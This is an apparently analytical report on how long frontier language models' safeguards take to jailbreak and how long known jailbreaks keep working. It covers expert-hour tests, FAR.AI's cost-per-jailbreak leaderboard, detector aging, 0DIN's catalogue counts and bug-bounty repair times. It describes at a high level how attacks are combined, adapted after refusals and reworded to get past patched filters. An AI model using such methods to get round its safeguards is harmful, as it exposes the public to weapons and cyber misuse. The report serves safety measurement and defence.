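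It does include a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Astra's safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family. They allowed 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99% for Sol. The test measured how often the safeguards refuse requests, but not how long a determined attacker would need to get past them.

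In the longest recorded search for a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding one. That total is hard to compare with the time one expert needs because it combines the hours of many people. If 200 people had shared the hours equally, each would have spent about five, less than the institute's team needed for GPT-5.5.

### FAR.AI's price list

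FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave heads, expresses effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI ran the same attacks on seven models in two rounds, in the weeks of 29 June and 13 July 2026. The team began with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

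The targets were 360 harmful requests, split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so a combination was tested on all 72 requests in a domain only if it first worked on at least 4 of 8 requests and then on at least half of 24 new ones. A combination that succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "universal", because a combination had to reach that threshold in only one domain.

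| Model | Found in 1,000 random tests | Found in 500 expert-guided tests | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

FAR.AI also found none in the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. On Grok 4.5, the red-teamer's combinations worked 77% of the time, compared with 6.3% for random ones. On Gemini, the rates were 46% and 1.8%. The red-teamer hadn't tailored the combinations to either model.

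On a sample of 600 answers, the automatic graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including a third of those in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score 67% and fail the 75% test. They can't be spread quite evenly, because ten expert-guided combinations did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the misses may partly explain why random search found no universal biology jailbreak in any of the four models in the table. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but they argue that the errors don't change the ranking.

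### Where the dollar figures come from

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, in which FAR.AI divided what it spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues point out two weaknesses in this. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and ten minor variations on a single idea shouldn't count as ten discoveries. They therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who works through the combinations one at a time and stops at the first success:

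average cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

The price per attempt is what the developer charges for the text going in and out. To save money, the attacker first tries each combination on 8 requests, and drops it if fewer than half succeed. A promising combination gets up to 103 attempts, the number needed to distinguish reliably between a true success rate of 75% and one of 85%. If a share s of the combinations passes the first screen, the average number of attempts is:

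8 + s × (103 − 8)

If 10% pass the screen, each combination takes an average of 17.5 attempts instead of 103. An attacker who skips the screen would need about 5 to 11 times as much effort, depending on the model and domain. A final adjustment raises the estimated effort if the successful combinations closely resemble one another.

The estimated cost of breaking a model's safeguards depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the public announcement, puts the cost for Grok 4.5's cyber safeguards at $24. The second estimate is $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the screen, which makes a fortyfold range for one model in one domain under the same attacks. The models rank in the same order under every method, so the leaderboard's ranking is more trustworthy than its dollar figures.

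When the search finds nothing, FAR.AI can estimate a lower bound on the average cost but not an upper one. If 1,000 combinations all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance that all 1,000 would fail. This estimate uses the rule of three, which puts the highest plausible rate at about three divided by the number of tries. At a 0.3% success rate, an attacker would need about 333 combinations on average, and multiplying that number by the cost of testing each one gives the lower bound.

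The resulting $14,200 is a bound on an average, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. At a success rate of 0.3%, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 combinations. Many combinations also share techniques, so 1,000 tries provide less information than 1,000 independent ones would.

The bound also depends on how much FAR.AI searched. A longer search that still found nothing would raise it, even if the safeguards stayed the same. The bound is $14,200 for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini in biology, so it can't be used to rank the two strongest models.

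None of these figures includes labour, and FAR.AI had already built the toolkit. Its announcement says that the prices measure difficulty, "not a price anyone would pay on a market". An expert's time can cost less than a blind search, since six hours at an assumed $200 an hour comes to $1,200, less than a tenth of the bound.

### How GPT-5.6 passed one test and failed another

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, while the UK institute found them in every round of its tests of GPT-5.6. Both results can be right, mainly because the attacks were different. FAR.AI wrote its attacks in advance, each with one message and sometimes a follow-up that stayed the same whatever the model answered. The institute's experts could study a refusal, change their approach and try again.

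Timm and colleagues left out methods that adapt to the target, including one from a 2026 paper by Davies and colleagues. They say these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models but cost too much to run across so many tests. Their results therefore describe resistance to known techniques in known combinations, which is what the leaderboard's "minimal standard" is meant to measure. A model that fails has an obvious problem, but an expert may still need only hours to jailbreak one that passes.

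FAR.AI also had less access than the institute. It used the ordinary paid service, which shows users little about what blocked a request. The institute could see which classifier had flagged a request and why the monitor had confirmed the flag. This must have shortened the institute's search, but nobody has published by how much. An outsider might have needed days to find what the institute found in hours, or might have been nearly as fast.

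The GPT-5.5 results hint that grey-box access doesn't fully explain the difference. FAR.AI found no jailbreak for that model either, while the institute found one in six hours, and OpenAI's account of the institute's test doesn't mention grey-box access. Adaptive attacks may have been enough. However, the two tests aren't directly comparable, because FAR.AI tested GPT-5.5 more than nine weeks after release and OpenAI had updated the safeguards since the institute's attack.

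The same goes for GPT-5.6. The institute ran its rounds while OpenAI was still changing the system, and FAR.AI tested Sol in the week after launch, when the reported jailbreaks should no longer have worked. The institute also tested long hacking tasks, whereas FAR.AI scored written answers. An attack that fails to get a dangerous recipe in one message might succeed over a long job, or the other way round.

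The leaderboard is probably the better guide to which model an unskilled criminal is likely to turn to, since such a person will mostly try what is already public. The institute's hours are more relevant for a well-funded group with time to experiment, though outsiders may need longer because they wouldn't have the grey-box view.

### Jailbreaks announced at launch

People often publicly claim to have found jailbreaks faster than testers did in any of these tests. They announced jailbreaks of OpenAI's GPT-5 within a day or two of its launch in August 2025, although the institute's team had worked with OpenAI to find and fix attacks on that model. Similar announcements follow most large releases.

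Davies explains how such a claim can be true even when a system card reports strong safeguards. A model might take 5 hours to break for biological misuse but only 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The developer can then accurately report the 5-hour figure even if someone posts an offensive answer on social media on launch day. Such posts usually show one answer to one request, whereas the institute is looking for a method that works repeatedly across the many exchanges a harmful project would need.

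Researchers don't agree on what counts as success either. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) note in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that a study may count any answer that isn't an explicit refusal, any substantive attempt to answer, or only an answer that achieves the harmful purpose. People who post jailbreaks on launch day rarely state which definition they are using. They may also leave out how many attempts failed, whether the answer was correct, and whether a web search would have found the same information. Many of these jailbreaks would probably rank as minor or narrow on Anthropic's scale.

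Launch-day jailbreak claims have a date, unlike most expert tests, so anyone can count the days from the launch to the post. The institute's best-known comparison gives carefully measured hours for two unnamed systems but no calendar dates. A launch-day claim would become real evidence if it included the number of requests that worked, the hours spent, and a comparison with a model that has no safeguards. Without those details, it shows only that some weakness existed on that day, which was already very likely.

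### Turning effort into a lag

Hours of effort measure how strong a safeguard was when someone tested it. Measuring the lag also requires the date on which the safeguard became strong enough, and a single test can't establish that date unless the safeguard passes on the first try. Suppose a model launches on 1 March, and testers attack it on the first of every month for up to ten expert-hours. They find a universal jailbreak after two hours in March and after six in April, but find none in May. If the standard is ten hours without a universal jailbreak, the lag is between 31 and 61 days. If the standard is five hours, the model passed by 1 April and the lag is at most 31 days.

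The public results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 don't form a series like that. The institute attacked each model around its launch, and neither card gives a later timing for the same model. The times were similar, at six hours in April and "within hours" by July, but OpenAI had added new classifiers, and the testers had more practice and a grey-box view of GPT-5.6. The times could be similar because stronger safeguards and stronger attackers cancelled each other out.

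Repeating a test helps only if enough of it stays the same. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has run its jailbreak test more than once. In the 2026 edition, Maple and colleagues sent 264 harmful prompts to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then inside known jailbreaks, one message at a time. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. An earlier edition found a gap of 19.8%.

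Maple and colleagues warn against reading that as a large improvement, because the models, prompts, attacks and graders had all changed. Three large models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. They may be robust, may have failed to understand the disguised requests, or may refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak. The benchmark measures how often ready-made attacks work and includes no search for new ones, so its percentages can't be converted into a time to jailbreak.

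OpenAI tested several models, without their production classifiers, on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 59.0% of the cyber prompts and Astra 91.5%. For severe biology requests, the figures were 10.3% and 98.2%. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released later in September, scored between those two models on both sets of prompts. The jump exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI had instructed other AI models to write the prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models, which were therefore bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the answers.

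FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 comes closest to a fair repeat, since it used the same attacks and the same standard two weeks apart. Timm and colleagues report that expert-guided testing found ten biology jailbreaks in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many as the older one, or more. By FAR.AI's standard, the lag for biology had ended by mid-July, subject to the reservation about the graders. The lag for chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats had not ended when the test was run, so the record is censored at that date.

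FAR.AI plans to test each major new model and to revise its standard as attacks improve. Both plans are sensible, but results under a revised standard won't be comparable with earlier ones unless FAR.AI also keeps running version 1.0. Expert timings need a similar control. If today's experts need seven hours to break a new model, they should also attack an old one that once took ten minutes. If they now break the old model in two minutes, the safeguards have improved about 210-fold, not the 42-fold you would get by comparing seven hours with the original ten minutes. For hosted models, this requires the developer to keep the old model and its old safeguards available to testers after other users have switched to newer models.

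## How long known jailbreaks keep working

Measuring how long jailbreaks last should be fairly easy, because retesting a known jailbreak takes only a copy of it and access to the model, not the skill needed to find a new one. A researcher could keep a dated list of jailbreaks and rerun them every few weeks. Each published study either dates its jailbreaks or retests them, but not both.

### Public prompts in 2023

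The first large study, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested models that are now several generations old. It collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and other sites between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

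The 240 days measure how long a prompt had been posted online, and a prompt can stay online long after it stops working. The main tests used versions of the two models frozen in March 2023, so a prompt from February and a prompt from October were tested on the same versions. The 95% therefore doesn't show that the older prompt still worked eight months later on the version then in use.

Start dates are uncertain too. One group of related prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, and Shen and colleagues found Discord users asking each other not to post them publicly, to avoid detection. A start date based on the prompts' arrival on Reddit would be almost five months late.

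The study retested jailbreak prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. For 55 prompts from the most widely shared groups, the average success rate was 68.5% on the March version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. On that last version, 39 of the 55 succeeded less than 10% of the time. A sample of 129 prompts from less popular groups averaged 16.2%, and three of them still worked more than 80% of the time. Almost all of the decline came between the June and November versions, which is hard to reconcile with a constant hazard.

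When Shen and colleagues asked their forbidden questions plainly, GPT-3.5 answered about 41% of them in March and 42% in November, so OpenAI hadn't made the model stricter about the questions themselves. But by November, adding a jailbreak prompt worked less well than asking plainly. The November version even refused to calculate 1 + 1 when one of the old prompts was attached. Shen and colleagues suspected that an undisclosed safeguard was reacting to the prompts. Small automatic changes to the wording then raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and beating a prompt's original rate usually took fewer than ten attempts.

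### How quickly a detector ages

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied how long a jailbreak detector stays accurate if nobody updates it, using data from the same period. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests, dated February to December 2023. About 900 of the jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection, which Piet's team checked by hand, discarding most of it as too specialised or not really jailbreaks.

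The other 3,000 are partly simulated. The team took 76 prompts from archived copies of a website where users voted on jailbreaks, then drew ten a day for ten months. They weighted half of the draws toward prompts with the most votes, to imitate novices, and half toward prompts gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. They paired each draw with its own harmful question.

Piet and colleagues trained a classifier on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, with the threshold set to wrongly flag one in a thousand harmless requests. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent chance of evading the detector, an attacker would need about 350 attempts for an even chance of success at the start, and about 12 at the end.

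Continuous retraining removed nearly all of the decline. Each week the existing classifier labelled the new requests, and the team trained its replacement on all the data so far. Humans labelled only the first month's data. Over the whole period, this raised the detection rate from 95.8% to 99.7%, as high as when humans labelled every example. In the final month of data, a classifier retrained monthly did as well as one retrained weekly.

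The method needs a good initial detector and jailbreaks that change gradually. A detector that started with one week of human labels and was retrained every two months did no better than one that was never retrained. The continuously retrained detector would have stopped 10% and 14% of the harmful answers produced by two kinds of automated attack that were absent from the data. A slower monitoring system, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

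These figures measure how fast a defence ages, not how long a jailbreak keeps working. The study treats the chatbot as fixed and changes only the detector, and misses build up because new prompts look less and less like the training data. A classifier can therefore pass its test on release day and, some months later, fail the same test updated with newer attacks. The hypothetical company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrains every 24 hours, though on Piet and colleagues' data, once a month would have been enough.

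That is probably too optimistic for a real service, because self-labelling should work well under the study's conditions. The study assumes attackers don't know about the detector and don't try to get round it. It also fills 3,000 places with 76 prompts, so each appears about 40 times on average, and next week's jailbreaks are largely last week's with a different question attached.

### Old attacks on newer models

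When researchers rerun known jailbreaks on newer models, the newer models usually resist them better. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama and eight GPT models, and success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within a family. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak robustness, found a 40.2% improvement in newer models on a standard public benchmark and 36.0% on a new dataset. The similar results suggest that the newer models hadn't just memorised the benchmark. But as many as 63% of attacks still succeeded against two of them, DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen-3-235B.

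An attack can also become less effective without failing completely. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) introduced a new attack, tested it in May 2026 alongside four older ones, and repeated the test on GPT-5.6 Sol after disclosing the results to developers. In the repeat test, all four older attacks scored 0% on one set of requests. In two cases, OpenAI's filters rejected the prompts before they reached the model. The new attack was much less effective than on the models tested in May, but it still worked some of the time. A survival table would have to list it as either working or not working, depending on the researcher's threshold.

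Stricter grading can also make a jailbreak appear to have stopped working. *JailMeter* counts an attack as successful only if the answer is complete and serves the original harmful purpose. By that standard, several methods did far worse than their inventors had reported, because the model had answered a different question. If a jailbreak's success rate is lower in a strict retest than in an old paper, the change in grading could therefore be the only reason.

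Some models are easier to jailbreak than the ones they replace. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran two automated attack methods on three Anthropic models, using the same 7,826 harmful requests and panel of five AI judges for each. The methods succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5, and 8.19% on the newer Fable 5.1. Most of the increase between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 came from the simpler method, which sends a single message and doesn't react to the answer. Its successes rose from 33 to 597.

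Franco points out a flaw in that comparison. An AI model writes the attacks, and the Fable 5.1 round used a newer model because the old one was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker could explain part of the eighteenfold increase, though probably not all of it.

Google's Gemma models had a similar dip in resistance to attacks. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, ran an automated search for attacks on four generations. The share of resulting attacks that worked was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. With only three searches per model, the differences aren't statistically significant, but every search on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every search on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. Gemma 3 was the first in the family to handle images, and Mitra suggests that the redesign may have disrupted its safety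 training.

In December 2025, the security company Giskard (2025) found that some new models resisted jailbreaks no better than their predecessors of 18 months earlier. *Adversarial Poetry and the Efficacy of AI Guardrails*, published the same month by F5, another security company, reported that GPT-5.1 lost about four points on F5's security score while its performance improved. Both companies sell products to customers worried about security, but the independent results are similar.

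FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 showed a gain in biology, but under random search, Timm and colleagues found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 overall. A single half-life for "Grok jailbreaks" would average biology, where no known jailbreaks remained, with four domains where the number hadn't fallen.

The counts also don't show turnover. If ten jailbreaks stop working and twelve that used to fail begin to work, the total rises by two, and a reader might conclude that none had stopped working. To estimate a half-life, a researcher needs the history of each jailbreak.

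### The prompt and the weakness behind it

A jailbreak prompt can stop working even when nobody has tried to block it. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 small models, some of which differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, and tested 91 jailbreak templates on them. When they repeated only the later training stage, which teaches a model to refuse, the same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs. When they repeated all the training from scratch on the same data, that fell to 27%.

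The best template usually didn't stay the best, but it may still have worked well. Chang and colleagues also found that the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked 93% as often on another model trained separately on the same data. These models have about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to commercial chatbots, which are far larger.

Mitra's attacks fared much worse on other models. When Mitra replayed the Gemma 3 attacks on Gemma 4, only 2.4% worked, compared with 33.7% on Gemma 3 itself. At most about 7% of the successful attacks can have survived the change. It looks like a thorough repair, but the attacks developed on newer models also mostly failed on Gemma 1, where between 4.7% and 7.9% worked. Nobody had repaired Gemma 1 against attacks from its own future. Most of these attacks had simply been fitted to one model. (The AI judge's verdicts are shaky,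 too. A larger judge confirmed 74% of the answers it had marked as harmful.)

The two studies are compatible if general prompts transfer to new models better than tailored ones. Chang and colleagues used templates that people had written to work on almost anything, while Mitra's search kept whatever prompts worked against one particular model. A tailored prompt will probably stop working at the next release, but a general one can keep working for several releases unless it becomes well known enough for developers to block it.

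Blocking a well-known jailbreak prompt often leaves the underlying weakness in place. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to do poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. Their own new versions, built from public techniques, worked well on Grok and Gemini. In Franco's tests, fixed templates, some of them years old, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The strongest method, which writes new prompts in response to refusals, succeeded in 8.52% and 5.02%, respectively.

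For each jailbreak, a retest should record the date the exact prompt stops working and the date the underlying weakness counts as fixed, meaning that a set number of new rewordings, say 20, also fail. Counting only the first date would reward developers for blocking specific strings of text. The second date is harder to establish, because a twenty-first rewording might still work, but it is closer to what an attacker cares about.

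### 0DIN's catalogue

0DIN, a bug bounty firm, pays outside researchers for jailbreaks and runs its whole catalogue against each new model at launch. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 of the firm's known jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

Fable 5 is probably harder to break than Opus 4.8. Franco also found this, but the success rate fell by about half, compared with 88% in 0DIN's count. Part of Fable 5's advantage may come from replying less often. Under Franco's strongest method, it replied to 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among attempts that got a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

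0DIN has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a scanner that checks models against known jailbreaks. Hall's article carries advertisements for the scanner and concludes that such checks are essential. The Fable 5 test also ended early because Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, three days after launch. It restored the model on 1 July. Hall calls 11 a minimum and expects the number to rise as researchers try their own techniques, but any jailbreaks found that way would be new and should not be counted as survivors.

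A bigger problem is that Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue. Nearly all of the jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.7 if the catalogue held 150, but only 3% did if it held 5,000. The catalogue can also grow between tests, because 0DIN keeps adding vulnerabilities that researchers report. Hall also doesn't define "worked". FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in Opus 4.8, for which 0DIN lists 91 jailbreaks, so 0DIN must have used different attacks, a less strict standard for success, or both.

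The series also covers only Anthropic's top models. 0DIN's *LLM Security Rankings*, a live table, ranked Grok as the most jailbroken model family over six months, followed by Google's Flash and then Anthropic's Haiku and Sonnet. A jailbreak that fails on a company's top model may still work on its cheaper ones.

### What half-life would the counts imply?

The half-life is the time between releases divided by the number of halvings. This holds if 0DIN tested the same catalogue each time, every jailbreak that worked on a newer model had also worked on the older one, and jailbreaks fail at a constant rate. Hall's article doesn't give dates for the Opus tests, so the right-hand column is based on an assumed gap of two months between model releases, for illustration only.

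| Step | Still working | Half-life in release intervals | Half-life if an interval is two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 91 of 130 | 1.94 | 3.9 months |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 11 of 91 | 0.33 | 0.7 months |
| Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 | 11 of 130 | 0.56 | 1.1 months |

The half-lives in the first two rows differ sixfold, so the assumption of a constant rate fails on the only data available to check it. In the simple waiting model, an attacker hoards a jailbreak only if its half-life is longer than about three months, so the attacker would save it for later at 3.9 months but use it at once at 0.7 months.

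Small changes to the other assumptions also change the half-life estimates considerably. If 20 of the 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 were added to the catalogue after the Opus 4.7 test, then only 71 of the original 130 still worked, and the first half-life drops from 3.9 months to 2.3, below the threshold. If the suspension cut off half of the Fable 5 run and the full count would have been 22, the second half-life rises from 0.7 months to 1.0.

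The 0DIN figures describe how many jailbreaks carry over to the next product. Even if the counts were perfect, they wouldn't show how long a jailbreak lasts on one model, because it can keep working on the old model until the developer fixes or retires that model. FAR.AI tested Opus 4.8 in the week of 29 June, almost three weeks after Fable 5 came out, so the older model was still available. A jailbreak that failed on Fable 5 could have kept working on Opus 4.8 for anyone willing to use a less capable model.

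No published dataset yet gives a reliable half-life for jailbreak prompts. Shen and colleagues' retest comes closest, because it used the same prompts on dated versions of one model. A prompt counts here as failed if it succeeds less than 10% of the time. The June average success rate of 67.1% is too high for half of the 55 prompts to have failed by then, but 39 failed on the November version. If all 55 had been in use on 1 March, their half-life would be between 104 and 250 days.

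Not all of the prompts were in use on 1 March. Some groups of prompts only appeared that summer, and the sample includes the latest prompt from each group, several of which were posted after the November version came out. The range also applies only to exact wordings, on one model, in 2023. Changing a few words in the best prompt brought it back to 85.7% on the November version, so the weakness it exploited still existed when the study ended.

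## How long reported jailbreaks take to fix

Unlike a half-life, time to fix counts only deliberate repairs and starts when the developer hears of the jailbreak. The developer's records should therefore contain every date needed to calculate it, but developers publish very few of those dates.

### From report to retest

After a report arrives, the developer decides how urgent it is (triage) and tries to reproduce the jailbreak. Engineers then build and deploy a fix, and testers attack again to check whether it works. A response looks faster if the count starts late or stops early. Heron's repair, for example, took 7 days from report to deployment and 21 from report to outside verification. If an engineer opened the report a day after it arrived and reproduced the jailbreak a day later, the developer could start the count at either of those points and say the repair took 6 days or 5.

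Under the May 2026 rules of its public security bounty, Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports of ordinary software flaws within three business days, but it sets no deadline for fixing them. The rules exclude jailbreaks, which researchers must send to a separate email address, and Anthropic publishes no target for acknowledging those reports. For the most severe class of jailbreaks, Anthropic promised in June 2026 to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, so the promise does not cover time spent disputing it. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

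Some reported jailbreaks cannot be reproduced. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, writes that Anthropic examined a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. If Anthropic is right, there was nothing to fix, and the case should be excluded from any table of repair times. Outsiders can't easily check, though, because Anthropic holds the records of what its model produced.

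Other reports may never reach anyone able to reproduce them. Barton-Cooper, Gleave's co-author on the jailbreak disclosure essay, emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak in October 2025, with screenshots of several seriously harmful answers. Barton-Cooper had received only an automated reply when the essay appeared at least nine months later. SpaceXAI may have fixed the jailbreak without replying, so even this case doesn't give a minimum time to fix.

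The essay also describes trying Google's reporting tools, a thumbs-down button and a form for legal complaints. The button produced no acknowledgement, and neither tool had a place to describe a method rather than a single bad answer. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta all exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. An outsider would struggle to establish even the date from which to measure how long those companies take to fix a jailbreak.

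### What the bounties recorded

Bug bounties should be the best source of dates, because every submission has a timestamp and someone has to decide whether to pay for it. Anthropic has published the most about its own bounties.

| Anthropic programme | Who took part | Rewards | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier bounty, two months | 183 active participants, over 3,000 hours | Up to $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
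| Public challenge, 3–10 February 2025 | 339 people who got past the first question, about 3,700 hours | $55,000 paid to four winners | One universal jailbreak, one borderline |
| Bounty on unreleased classifiers, May 2025 | Invited researchers | Up to $25,000 | No separate count |
| Continuing biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 per new universal jailbreak | None in the programme's terms |
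| Fable 5 cyber programme, from mid-2026 | Anyone | Unpaid | None in the launch announcements |

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first two programmes. In the first, participants had to use a single jailbreak to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No one succeeded, but the classifiers protecting the model were a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run, so the result is weak evidence of how well a deployable safeguard would have worked.

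The public challenge used eight questions about chemical weapons. The system held for five days, and then four participants cleared all eight questions on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another's was borderline. It left the classifiers unchanged throughout so everyone would face the same target. This was a sensible way to measure the strength of the defences, but it meant that nobody measured how long a fix would take. Anthropic argued that on a real service it could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and updated its defences, which is probably true but wasn't tested in the challenge.

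Anthropic (2025) ran the May bounty on Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May, then moved the participants to a new programme for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May. That month, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) disclosed that its bounty and other red-teaming had found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and that the company had "effective remediations available for all of these". A remedy can be available for weeks before anyone deploys it, for instance because it blocks too many harmless requests.

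None of the announcements for these programmes gives a date for any fix, partly because of confidentiality terms. A participant in the continuing biology bounty knows when they submitted a jailbreak and could retest it daily until it failed. But under the terms of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, they can't disclose a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has resolved it. OpenAI's biology bounties have similar terms. Gleave quotes a rule that places all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. Outsiders therefore depend on the two companies to publish their own response times.

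The Fable 5 programme is more open. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers whose models it affects. If participants note their dates, the programme could produce a public record of repair times. However, the programme doesn't pay, which may limit submissions. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that a $26,000 reward for a jailbreak that took 50 hours works out at $520 an hour, but that figure applies only to winners. Averaged over the hours all participants spent, the public challenge paid about $15 an hour. Researchers with good techniques may not want to work for free, and those willing to may mostly find easier jailbreaks, which could also be easier to fix.

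Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to send a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons. This is slightly overstated for biology at Anthropic, whose *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page has a form for universal jailbreaks that extract information about biological threats. The complaint seems fair for chemical weapons and for most other developers.

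### Repairs made before launch

Tests before a release give slightly better evidence, because the launch sets a deadline. OpenAI says it had dealt with the findings of all four private firms on GPT-5.6 by launch, 36 days after they got access. If so, no repair took longer than that, and a jailbreak reported on 1 July must have been fixed within eight days. Without report dates, 36 days is the best upper limit available, and the typical repair could have taken anywhere from an afternoon to a month.

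OpenAI also chose the launch date. A developer that waits for its last repair before launching can always report that it fixed everything in time, however slow it was. The useful figure would be how long each repair took, or how many days the repairs delayed the launch.

OpenAI's wording is weaker for the UK AI Security Institute's findings on the same model. It says it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the specific jailbreaks, which doesn't quite mean that they no longer work. The institute never verified the fix for GPT-5.5 because of the configuration problem.

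OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5's launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate outside campaigns in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI ran this retest itself, and its claim doesn't cover jailbreaks that it hadn't verified or had rated as less severe.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK institute tested the company's biology safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 that August. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, for example where harmful material could pass in or out without triggering moderation. Others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further. A configuration change might take hours and a round of training much longer, so the average repair time across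 all the reports would depend heavily on the mix of fixes.

The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal attack on the full system now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. Those warnings would probably have got a real attacker banned, but OpenAI had switched off bans for the testers. The institute's judgement is more informative than a count of closed reports because it kept looking for new attacks rather than only retesting the ones it had already reported.

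### Fixing one jailbreak or the whole class

A developer can fix only the reported jailbreak, or fix the class it belongs to so that variations fail as well. Fixing reported jailbreaks can leave others working. The institute kept finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 while OpenAI worked on the ones already reported. OpenAI eventually reduced the success rate of its own best automated attack to 0%, but that result applied only to that attack.

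Fixing a whole class of jailbreaks usually takes more work than patching one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a universal jailbreak that government testers developed against its classifiers. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to remove the underlying weakness instead of patching only that jailbreak. The announcement also mentions some weaknesses that Anthropic had already patched and another universal jailbreak that it was still using to improve its defences. All three types of case would belong in a survival table, the last as a censored record, but the announcement gives no dates for them.

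Work on a whole class of flaws can also distort the figures for individual reports. In May 2026, Anthropic was building a broad fix for flaws that bypassed the permission prompts in Claude Code, its programming tool. It warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of such flaws as duplicates. This was reasonable, but it would shorten the measured time from submission to closure while the weakness stayed open. The time to fix a class should run from the earliest report to the day when new variations also fail.

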